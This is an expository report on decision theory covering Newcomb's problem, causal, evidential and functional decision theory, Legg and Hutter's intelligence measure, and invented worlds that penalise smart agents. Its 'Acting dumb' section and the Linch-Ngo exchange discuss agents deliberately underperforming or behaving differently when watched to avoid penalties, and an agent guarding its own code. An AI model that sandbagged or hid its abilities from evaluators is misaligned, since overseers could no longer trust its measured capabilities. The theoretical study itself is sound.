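# Decision problems that penalise intelligence or reward anti-induction, and whether they matter for agent design

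## Agents, predictors and the two invented worlds

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is not certain what its choices will lead to. Researchers often test a decision rule by inventing a strange situation and working out how an agent that followed the rule would fare. This report is about two such situations. In one, an all-knowing being punishes agents for being intelligent. In the other, past patterns reliably fail to continue, so an agent does well by expecting the opposite of what experience suggests.

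Cleverness and learning from experience usually help an agent get what it wants. Both invented worlds are defined to remove that link, so people bring them up when arguing about what intelligence is and whether any one way of choosing is best. Participants in a 2021 online exchange about how to define intelligence discussed both worlds, and one of them set the two aside as contrived.

### A coin game

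Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. An agent is anything that acts. Its environment is everything it interacts with. The environment receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A reward is a number that measures how good the agent's current situation is.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates these terms with a game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses the number of heads before they settle. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and the observation is how the coins land. The reward is $1 for a correct guess and $0 for a wrong one. Nobody has to state the player's goal separately, because the environment determines the rewards.

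A policy is the full rule for what an agent would do after every possible history of observations. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and so is "guess 1, but switch to 2 after two double heads in a row". A decision procedure is the internal method by which the agent arrives at its choices. Suppose one player carries a note that reads "say 1" and obeys it. Another works out the odds afresh in every round, finds that two fair coins show exactly one head half the time, and says 1. They follow the same policy using different procedures, so nobody who saw only their guesses could tell them apart. Legg and Hutter formally define an agent as a function from the history so far to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. Because this definition leaves open how the agent computes the function, the two players are the same agent under it.

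Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome; in this game it can be dollars. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability if the agent takes that action. With fair coins, guessing 1 has an expected utility of 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.50. Guessing 0 has an expected utility of $0.25, as does guessing 2.

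Those calculations assume fair coins. A player who is unsure needs a prior, meaning the probabilities assigned to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. Suppose the player gives 90% to fair coins and 10% to a bent pair, each of which lands heads nine times in ten. The bent pair would show two heads 81% of the time and one head 18% of the time. At the outset, guessing 1 is worth 0.9 × $0.50 + 0.1 × $0.18, or about $0.47, and guessing 2 is worth about $0.31. If both coins then land heads in each of the first two rounds, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence, raises the probability of bent coins from 10% to about 54%. Guessing 2 is now worth about $0.55 and guessing 1 about $0.33, so the player switches.

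That switch is an example of induction. The more often a pattern has held, the more the player expects it to continue. The evidence alone did not force the switch, since a player who had ruled out bent coins from the start would have kept saying 1. Legg and Hutter make a similar point with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone expects 10 next, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, and it gives 58 for the fifth. Both rules fit the observations equally well, and people answer 10 because they favour the simpler one, a preference known as Occam's razor.

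### Newcomb's problem

The coins land the same way no matter who is guessing. The problem is harder when the environment contains something that can predict the agent. The standard example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both. In the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's retelling, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor is Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy that has been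 right on all 100 occasions anyone has observed. This report uses the name Omega for any imagined being that predicts agents reliably and rewards or penalises them by a stated rule.

| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, by the statistician Neal (2026), sets out several conditions that matter in Newcomb's problem. The agent must have ample time to think after the boxes are filled, because earlier thinking could causally influence the prediction. The agent plays only once and cares only about the money. The predictor must also be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. High overall accuracy is not enough, because if 99% of people took both boxes, a predictor that always forecast "both" would be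 right 99% of the time, but every one-boxer would find an empty box.

Now suppose the predictor is 99% accurate in the required sense. For an agent who takes one box, the chance that the million is there is 0.99. For an agent who takes both, it is 0.01. The expected payoffs are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

By this calculation, one-boxing comes out ahead whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

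The expected values can also be calculated another way, because the opaque box is already either full or empty when the agent chooses. If p is the probability that it is full, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the argument with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to end up with as much money as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent knows the advice without hearing it.

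Philosophers have not agreed on which sum should guide the choice, though Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate. Neal favours taking two boxes when the predictor relies on statistical patterns in human behaviour. If the predictor instead simulates the agent's thoughts, Neal favours taking one box, because the agent could not tell whether it was the original or the simulation.

### Three decision theories

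Both sums are expected utilities, but the probabilities mean different things in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a simpler case that helps show why this matters. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she may as well not study. Her mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. Everyone therefore agrees that the probabilities must be allowed to vary with the act. The disagreement is over which kind of connection between act and outcome should count.

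Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. It uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so whatever the act is evidence of counts for or against it. EDT recommends one-boxing because one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is in the box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects. It gives facts that the act cannot influence the same probability whichever act the agent considers. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are such a fact, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. Critics object that one-boxers end up richer, and CDT's defenders reply that the problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality.

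*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) gives a compact notation for the difference between EDT and CDT. EDT picks the act *a* with the highest E(U | A = *a*), the average utility among cases where agents in fact do *a*. CDT picks the act with the highest E(U(*a*)), the average utility that would result if an outside intervention set the act to *a* and changed only what is causally downstream of it.

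Functional decision theory (FDT) is the newest of the three. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best result. A good predictor has, in effect, computed the same function in advance, much as two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum without being connected. If the function's output is "one box", the prediction was very probably "one box" too, so FDT recommends one-boxing.

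FDT and EDT agree in Newcomb's problem but disagree in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is harmless but a lesion gives people both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, lung cancer. EDT in its standard form recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. CDT recommends smoking, since abstaining cannot remove a lesion. FDT also recommends smoking, because the lesion does not model the agent's reasoning, so the agent's health would have been the same had it decided differently. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a gap in FDT. The theory requires an agent to consider what would follow if a fixed function had a different output from its actual one, and nobody yet has a satisfactory general account of how to do that.

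Newcomb's problem belongs to a wider class called Newcomblike problems. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes these as problems in which some other part of the environment behaves like the agent, either because it is a very similar agent or because it contains a good enough model of the agent. Such problems fit awkwardly into the framework of the coin game. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that classical reinforcement learning assumes an environment whose behaviour does not depend on the agent's policy. Newcomb's predictor violates this assumption because it responds, before the agent acts, to what the agent would do.

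### The two worlds

Omega can respond to more than a predicted choice. In the first invented world, it penalises every agent that it judges to be smart.

For example, suppose Omega runs the coin game. Before the first round, it applies a fixed test of smartness to each player and fines those it judges smart $200. The game then runs for 100 rounds with fair coins. The player with the note and the player who calculates the odds both say 1 every time, and each can expect to win about $50. If Omega's test picks out players who calculate, the first player gains about $50 overall and the second loses about $150. Better guessing could not make up for the fine, because the most anyone can win in 100 rounds is $100.

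Omega uses a test fixed in advance to sort all possible agents into the smart and the rest, and it sets the penalty high enough that every smart agent does worse than every other agent, whatever the agents do in the game. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, any agent that Omega expects to take one box gets the million, however it reached that decision.

The description "Omega penalises smart agents" doesn't specify how Omega identifies them. Omega might inspect an agent's decision procedure for planning, memory and abstraction. Or it might look only at the agent's policy, and class the agent as smart if that policy would earn high rewards across a long list of other problems. If the two coin players would also act alike in all those other problems, only the first test can distinguish them.

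In the second invented world, which does not require Omega, predictions made by induction fail and their opposites succeed. Agents there succeed by using anti-induction, which means expecting a pattern to be less likely to continue the more often it has held.

One coin is enough for an exact version. The player guesses heads or tails and wins $1 for being right. Under a simple inductive rule, the estimated probability of heads after *h* heads and *t* tails is (*h* + 1)/(*h* + *t* + 2), which is 4/5 after three heads and no tails. The coin's true chance of heads is always one minus this estimate, so after three heads it is 1/5. The inductive player then says heads and can expect $0.20 from the toss, while the anti-inductive player says tails and can expect $0.80. The anti-inductive player has the advantage whenever past heads and tails are unequal in number. Long runs are rarer than with a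 fair coin, and the probability that the first three tosses are all heads is 1/24 instead of 1/8.

"The opposite" of a prediction is clear only when there are two possible outcomes. Someone who rejects 10 as the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 still has every other number to choose from. The coin in this version is also set against one particular inductive rule. Inductive methods can disagree with one another, so an exact description of an anti-inductive world has to state which predictions fail in it.

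The coin also behaves the same way for everyone, unlike Omega. Its chances depend only on earlier tosses, so anyone who says tails after three heads has the same 80% chance of being paid, whether they chose tails by calculation, out of superstition or by reading it off a note.

So a player who calculates ends up poorer than one who follows instructions on a scrap of paper, and a player who learns from experience ends up poorer than one who concludes the opposite from it. Do such worlds show anything about what intelligence is or what makes a choice rational?

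## Whether being smarter can make an agent do worse

Whether intelligence cost anyone money in Omega's coin game depends on whether we define it as a set of mental abilities or as whatever produces good results. Under the first definition, the calculating player was the smart one and lost money because of it, but under the second, that player was not being smart in that game.

### Intelligence as results

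Legg and Hutter side with results. They collected definitions from psychologists, found that many described an individual succeeding at its goals in surroundings it did not fully know, and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A definition like this is behavioural, meaning that it ranks agents only by the results they achieve. Their formula gives each agent a single score, Υ (upsilon):

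Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, treated purely as a policy.
- μ is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. Rewards are never negative here, so a penalty means missing out on reward.
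- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit of program halves it, so simple environments count for more.

Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.8 in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third would score 0.30. An agent that earned 0.5, 0.5 and 1 would score about 0.22. The first agent is more intelligent by this measure but does far worse in the third environment.

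So no agent can be smarter in this sense and do worse across the whole weighted set, because "smarter" means having the higher total. A smarter agent can still do worse in a single environment, and Legg and Hutter give an example. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Players who say yes get the note. By the 13th round any sensible player has worked this out and says yes, but this time the questioner shoots them. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say no by chance and live. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. They want a measure that rewards good reasoning on average, even if it sometimes ends badly.

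### Intelligence as mental abilities

A cognitive definition ranks agents by abilities such as planning, memory and abstraction. Legg and Hutter quote one, signed by 52 experts, that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Psychologists' standard classification of such abilities is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes it as a hierarchy with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as memory and processing speed below that, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) applies a cognitive approach to machines, assessing the breadth and depth of their abilities, and finds that current systems are much stronger in some abilities than in others.

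Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and they allow that different abilities might have the same effect. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses well only because it looks up every reply in a gigantic table. If such a table got good results in a wide range of environments, Legg and Hutter would call it intelligent. Someone with a cognitive definition of intelligence could say that it has none, because it only looks up stored answers.

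The two approaches often agree. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. A learner that cannot connect its current action with its last one misses the pattern, but a learner with a slightly longer memory finds it. In another example, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and collect a much bigger one on the way down. The agent has to look two steps ahead to see that climbing is worth it. In these cases better memory and planning improve results, without being defined as abilities that do so.

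### The exchange between Linch and Ngo

*AGI safety from first principles*, a 2020 report by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, paraphrased Legg's definition of intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. In June 2021 a commenter called Linch asked under the report on the Effective Altruism Forum whether the two approaches could differ. Linch thought the paraphrase changed the meaning, and gave the example of a child who completes a set of IQ-test puzzles without any particular interest in doing so.

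Ngo replied that an environment and its rewards already make up a task. The agent's body is also part of the environment, so the agent only sends instructions. Ngo had added the word "cognitive" so that readers wouldn't think a stronger agent was more intelligent.

Linch was partly persuaded, then asked whether Legg's definition allows a smarter agent to do worse *ex ante*, meaning in expectation and not just through bad luck. Ngo said there definitely are such cases and gave two examples. In the first, Omega penalises all smart agents. In the second, agents notice different crucial considerations at different levels of intelligence, so their success rises and falls as intelligence increases.

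Linch replied with an example in which every environment offers option A, worth 10 units of expected utility ("utils"), option B, worth −10, and option C, worth 20. An agent that thinks a little picks A, one that thinks harder finds a clever reason to pick B, and one that thinks harder still sees through that reason and picks C. The second agent does 20 utils worse than the first despite thinking more. But under Legg's definition it is the least intelligent of the three, however sophisticated its algorithm, so the example does not show a smarter agent doing worse.

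Ngo and Linch had been answering different questions. Ngo meant that being smarter can hurt in an individual environment, while Linch was asking about all environments taken together. On that reading, Ngo agreed with Linch but did not see a problem. Ngo argued that if more memory or computing power made an agent do worse across all environments, there could be only two explanations. Someone might have chosen the environments in a "very gerrymandered way", in which case we should use a wider set. Or the change might have put the agent in "a valley of bad thinking", in which case we should accept that more of a usually valuable trait had made it less intelligent.

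The first half of this reply works well against Linch's example, where every environment has the same trap. Legg and Hutter's set E is about as wide as a set of computable environments can be, although each one's weight still depends on the reference machine. As for the second half, such valleys do exist, at least locally. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites findings that larger language models may do worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks, and that giving a model more reasoning steps can lower its accuracy. These losses on particular tasks don't show that size or extra reasoning does harm overall, and the general trend is in the opposite direction. In a 2022 interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo said that faster and bigger brains seem to "get better at doing a bunch of stuff".

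Linch also expected being smart to lead to good outcomes, but wanted this to be a hypothesis that evidence could overturn, whereas Legg's definition makes it true by stipulation. Linch would have preferred to test the hypothesis on environments that reflect questions likely to come up in the real world.

The complaint is right in one respect. IQ scores predict how well people do at school, and this is worth knowing only because IQ tests measure something other than school results. If intelligence meant doing well at school, there would be nothing to discover. But under Legg and Hutter's definition, we can still ask empirically whether more memory, planning or computation raises an agent's Υ, and the answer could be no. A cognitive definition lets us ask the same question more naturally, as whether being smarter helps an agent do better.

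In the same comment, Linch set aside both the Omega case and the world where anti-induction works as "contrived enough to be a relatively small slice of realistic possibilities". Linch did not estimate how small, and was more interested in agents that earn trust by proving they are less capable. Ngo liked that example but wanted a cognitive definition for a different reason. Ngo thought it would give more insight into artificial general intelligence even if both definitions ranked every possible agent identically. Linch thought the cases where the rankings differ were the important ones. Both concluded that they probably didn't disagree about anything important.

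### Acting dumb

Omega can penalise smart agents only if it can recognise them. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment receives only the agent's actions, so two agents that act alike have the same expected reward, whatever happens inside them. If any unintelligent agent avoids the penalty, a smart agent that knows the rule can avoid it too by taking the same actions.

Suppose Omega tries to punish cleverness in the coin game by looking only at the guesses and fining a player $200 for saying 1 in more than 50 of the 100 rounds. The player with the note says 1 every time and loses about $150 overall. A player who knows the rule and can calculate does best, by saying 1 in 50 rounds and 0 in the other 50. That player pays no fine and can expect $37.50, which is the most anyone can expect without being fined.

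An environment that receives only an agent's actions can therefore penalise behaviour that smart agents would otherwise choose, but not intelligence itself. Legg and Hutter's sum includes only environments of this kind, so it excludes Ngo's example if Omega looks inside the agents.

The argument assumes that the agent learns the rule in time. In the game with the $10 notes, the first sign of danger is the gunshot. Similarly, if Omega fines $200 for an opening guess of 1, which is the best opening guess with fair coins, a player who hasn't been told the rule has no earlier round to learn it from. Acting dumb from the second round onwards won't recover the money. Even here, the fine is for the guess, so the player with the note pays it too.

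Agents that fear irreversible penalties can also become too cautious. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. In one possible environment, taking a certain action causes the agent's program to vanish for a step. Once the agent thinks this environment is likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it will never find out if the danger has passed.

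Acting dumb is harder when the environment can simulate what the agent would do in situations that never arise. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) studies such "extended" environments and proves that two agents can act identically for ever and still receive different rewards. In its example, the environment simulates the agent to see what it would do just after taking action *b*, and gives a reward of 1 if the answer is action *a*. One agent always takes *a*. The other takes *a* unless it has already taken *b*, in which case it takes *b*. Neither ever takes *b*, so they act identically, but the first receives 1 and the second receives 0.

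In another environment from Alexander and colleagues, a quarter of rooms contain a button. Pushing it earns 1, and leaving it alone costs 1. In a room without a button, the agent loses 1 if it would have pushed one and gains 1 if it would not. An agent that always pushes averages −0.5 per turn, and one that never pushes averages +0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps, and their averages ranged from about −0.24 to −0.50. To do well, an agent has to leave the button alone whenever it finds one and lose 1 each time, so pretending to dislike buttons when it is being watched is not enough.

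A third environment rewards an agent for ignoring rewards. It reruns the history with every reward set to zero and checks whether the agent would have acted the same way. An agent that learned to ignore rewards because doing so earned it more reward may fail the check, since the rerun removes the evidence it learned from.

If the note-reader and the calculator have identical policies, Omega cannot tell them apart even by simulating them. To fine only the calculator, it has to read the code. Ring and Orseau consider environments that can both read and rewrite an agent's program. Such an environment can replace the original agent with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action.

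An agent can't fool an Omega that reads code by acting stupid. It would have to make itself stupid, and sometimes that would be the best choice. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes an agent that can earn more than it could in any other way if it makes itself unable to choose any further actions. An agent that maximises utility would accept this offer, but if it has misunderstood the terms, it ends up with very little and can no longer act to fix the mistake. Changing itself also doesn't help if Omega inspects the code before the agent has had a chance to change it, as in the original coin game.

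Legg and Hutter's definition can be widened to include such cases. Alexander and colleagues propose a version of Υ that includes environments able to simulate the agent, and *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposes a measure for agents that the environment computes and can modify. Linch's complaint applies again to any such score, because if intelligence is defined as the total over the wider set of environments, a more intelligent agent cannot do worse over that set.

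### One scale or several

Omega also needs to know which agents count as smart, but there may be no single ranking of agents by intelligence, which would make a threshold hard to set. If Omega were itself a computer program, it could not use Υ exactly, because Υ depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. Much like Legg and Hutter, they define it as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. But they see no non-arbitrary way to weight the many kinds of goal and environment. One reasonable model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another equally reasonable model might give it a very different number. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it can be superhuman at one task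 and fail at another that most people find easy.

Weighting environments by simplicity is meant to avoid this arbitrariness, but it only partly succeeds. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines and simple reference machines. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) goes further than Chilson and Schwitzgebel and argues that intelligence is too unstable a concept for evaluating AI, and that generality would serve better. Ngo was less concerned in the interview with Filan, and called a single scale "a good first approximation". Size also has several dimensions, Ngo pointed out, but we can still say that some machines are bigger than people.

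For current AI models, test results mostly support that. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. Some of this reflects progress over time, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Release date explained about half the variation in the leading factor. Three factors predicted a model's score on a left-out benchmark slightly better than one did, but one factor did better when the prediction method was based on decision trees.

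*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise finds that one capability score predicts benchmark results well, but notes an analysis that found a second component, which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A single score may also be becoming less adequate. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) reports an analysis of 39 models in which the main component's share of the variation fell from as much as 92% to roughly 64% as models specialised in reasoning appeared.

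These correlations describe models that people have built and tasks that people thought worth testing, so they don't show how every possible agent would do in every possible environment. No benchmark includes an Omega that punishes ability, for example. We can compare some agents without a scale of intelligence. An agent that gains memory and loses nothing else is smarter on any cognitive definition that counts memory, and we can ask whether the extra memory helps. But if one agent codes well and sees badly while another does the reverse, Omega has to decide how much each ability counts before it can tell which agent is smarter and should be fined.

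## Rewarding a choice and rewarding the way it was made

Omega's fine on smart players seems unfair in a way that losing a coin toss doesn't. A player who loses a coin toss could have won by guessing differently, but a player Omega has classed as smart loses the $200 whatever they guess. If an agent loses money because of how it thinks, regardless of what it chooses, the loss is poor evidence that it chooses badly. Decision theorists have tried to turn this intuition into a definition of a fair problem, and they disagree about whether Newcomb's problem is fair.

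### Act, policy and procedure

In the coin game without Omega, a player's payoff depends only on luck and the player's act. In Newcomb's problem, it also depends on which act the predictor expected. A predictor can even respond to parts of an agent's policy that the agent never carries out. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a blackmailer with information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has a program that will publish the information unless the victim sends her $1,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She is a perfect predictor, and she starts the program and sends the victim a letter only if she foresees that the victim would then pay. A victim who would refuse never gets a letter, and so benefits from a policy of refusing without ever having to refuse.

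A payoff can also depend on the agent's decision procedure. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky imagines a being that rewards people who describe their options in English and choose whichever comes last in the alphabet. Someone who picks the same option for any other reason gets nothing. If the options are "take both boxes" and "take one box", the alphabetical chooser takes one box, because "one" comes after "both". An agent that wants the million may also take one box. Newcomb's predictor would pay both agents, but this being would pay only the alphabetical chooser.

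Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent has no false beliefs about it and the payoff "depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". Behaviour here includes predicted behaviour. Under this definition, a problem can fairly reward an act or a policy but not a decision procedure.

A swap test can make this more exact. It replaces the agent with another that has a different decision procedure but the same policy in the problem. The problem passes if no such swap changes the expected payoff. Let *d* be a decision procedure, π(*d*) the policy it yields and U(*d*) its expected payoff. The problem passes if, for some function *f*, U(*d*) = *f*(π(*d*)) for every *d*. The ordinary coin game passes, because the player who reads the note and the player who calculates the odds can expect the same winnings. The game fails if Omega reads their code and fines only the player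 who calculates.

Yudkowsky and Soares need such a definition because they accept that no decision theory does best everywhere, since someone can always set up a problem that penalises a theory's followers for following it. They hope one theory might match or beat its rivals in every fair problem, and they think FDT is a promising candidate. They concede they can't yet define fairness formally. Part of the difficulty is that a game that punishes anyone who takes the same action as a copy of an FDT agent seems rigged against FDT, even though it penalises players only for what they do.

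### Hard cases for the definition

Newcomb's problem passes the swap test if the predictor works by simulating the agent. Every procedure that outputs "one box" then leads to the million, even one that picks alphabetically. The problem still passes if the predictor makes random errors, as long as they are equally likely for every agent.

But a predictor could be just as accurate without examining how the agent chooses. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) consider a predictor that uses only eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. Suppose also that half the population has blue eyes, and that 99% of everyone else takes one box. The predictor would then be right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, just as in the standard problem. Yet an agent who takes one box will find it empty if they have blue eyes, and will probably get the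 million if they have brown eyes. This version is unfair, but you couldn't tell that from the predictor's accuracy alone. Levinstein and Soares say that an FDT agent who knew how this predictor worked would take both boxes.

Suppose Omega fills the opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will consciously endorse taking one box, whatever the agent then does. One agent endorses one-boxing after some thought and takes one box. Another has no opinion and takes one box because it was told to in a note. Both make the same choice, but only the first gets the million, so the problem is unfair. An agent that endorsed one-boxing but misread the instructions and took both boxes would get the most, $1,001,000. If Omega instead paid agents for pressing a button marked "I endorse one-boxing", the problem would be fair, because pressing a button is an act, whether or not the agent means it.

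Another example from Yudkowsky and Soares is a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The mind reader rewards behaviour in a different problem, which is why their definition of fairness includes the words "in the dilemma at hand". Fairness therefore depends on where a problem begins and ends. Suppose an agent knows that it will meet the mind reader today and face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and that both predictors are perfect. If we treat the two days as one problem, it is fair. An agent with a policy of two-boxing gets $1,000,000 today and $1,000 tomorrow, while one with a policy of one-boxing gets nothing today and $1,000,000 tomorrow, so two-boxing earns $1,000 more in total.

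The same thing happens if Omega infers smartness from test results, for example by fining anyone who scored above 80% in an exam a month before the coin game. The coin game on its own is unfair, because two players who make the same guesses can end up $200 apart. The exam and the game together make a fair problem, and a smart candidate who knows about the fine can avoid it by getting enough questions wrong. A candidate who learns of the fine only after the exam can't do this. But that candidate lacked accurate beliefs about the problem during the exam, and Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their definition to agents that have them.

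People often care why someone acted as they did. Suppose two colleagues each hand in a lost wallet, one out of honesty and the other because a camera was pointing at it. If their manager finds out, she will trust the honest one more, mainly because the other might keep a wallet found in an empty street. She is responding to a policy that covers more situations than this one. Sometimes, though, people care about the motive itself. Someone who learns that a friend's kindness was calculated may be hurt even if the friend would have been just as kind in every possible situation. Dealing with such a person is an unfair problem by the definition, but "unfair" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that the problem is rare or cruel, or that the hurt person is unjust.

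### Does Newcomb's problem reward irrationality?

Defenders of CDT have long argued that Newcomb's problem rewards bad reasoning. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, concluded that if a good predictor richly rewards the irrationality it expects, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". In his view, two-boxers could not have chosen to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose.

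The charge can be set out in six steps:

1. When the agent chooses, the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and the choice has no causal effect on which.
2. Either way, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one.
3. If one act brings more than another whatever the facts that the agent cannot causally affect, it is irrational to choose the other.
4. So taking one box is irrational.
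5. The predictor gives the million to agents it expects to take one box.
6. So the predictor rewards expected irrationality, and the wealth of one-boxers doesn't show that they chose well.

One-boxers can accept steps 1, 2 and 5, but they reject step 3. Followers of EDT reject it because they deny that only causal effects matter. Followers of FDT reject it because they say the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision function, so they don't treat the box's contents as fixed when they compare the options.

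One-boxers have their own argument, named after the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) quotes a version by the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price: one-boxers get more on average than two-boxers, everyone can see this in advance, and it is rational to take an option that everyone knows does better on average, so it is rational to take one box. Two-boxers agree that one-boxers get more on average but deny that this makes one-boxing rational, because the average compares people who had different amounts in front of them.

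Lewis wondered whether one-boxers should at least accept Gibbard and Harper's general moral, that a good enough predictor can make irrational choosers rich whatever rationality turns out to be. Lewis found that they need not. Suppose the predictor convincingly announces that it will leave the million only for agents it expects to make whichever choice is irrational according to EDT. Let *x* be the probability that the million is there if the agent takes one box, and *y* the probability if it takes both. EDT favours one box if *x* exceeds *y* by more than 0.001, because $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000. There are three possibilities:

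- EDT favours both boxes. The predictor then rewards one-boxing, which puts *x* near 1 and *y* near 0. But with those numbers EDT favours one box.
- EDT favours one box. The predictor then rewards two-boxing, which puts *x* near 0 and *y* near 1. But with those numbers EDT favours both boxes.
- EDT is indifferent. Neither choice is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million, and *x* and *y* are both near 0. But with those numbers EDT favours both boxes.

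Every case leads to a contradiction, so no predictor could do what this one announces. If a predictor convincingly promises to reward a choice, that choice becomes rational by EDT's standard. EDT's followers can therefore consistently deny that a predictor could reward irrational choices, unless the reward is a surprise. Lewis, a committed two-boxer, called the dispute a standoff.

The proof covers only rewards for choices. If a being paid people for following CDT, regardless of what they chose, EDT's followers would end up poorer, and they could predict this.

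### Envying a choice

*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* quotes a passage in which the philosopher James Joyce defends two-boxing. In it, a psychologist predicts whether Rachel and Irene will each accept or refuse an extra $1,000. Rachel accepts it and Irene refuses. When Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich, Rachel says the psychologist knew she was the type to take the money, so $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene asks if Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel admits that she does, but says that wishing for Irene's options doesn't mean she approves of Irene's choice.

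Yudkowsky replies that a rational person should never envy someone else's mere choice. If Omega rewarded a gene, it would make sense to envy people who had the gene. But Omega rewards everyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasoning. Rachel could take one box too, so Yudkowsky advises her to do that instead of envying the people who do. Yudkowsky doesn't regard this argument as conclusive against CDT.

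Joyce and Yudkowsky disagree about what Rachel would have got if she had refused the money. Joyce's Rachel holds the prediction fixed. The psychologist had already judged her to be the type that accepts, so refusing would have left her with nothing. Yudkowsky lets the prediction vary with the choice, so if Rachel were someone who refused, the psychologist would have expected it. Whether Rachel envies Irene's options or only Irene's choice depends on whether the prediction is held fixed, so Yudkowsky's principle won't persuade anyone who accepts step 3.

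The two sides agree about what to do before the prediction. If Rachel could bind herself then to refuse the $1,000, CDT would recommend it, because the commitment would cause the psychologist to expect a refusal. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT would not recommend committing not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, since the commitment would not prevent cancer. They take this to show that the two problems differ in a way that matters for decisions. Two-boxers can accept the difference and still say that committing before the prediction is a different act from choosing after it.

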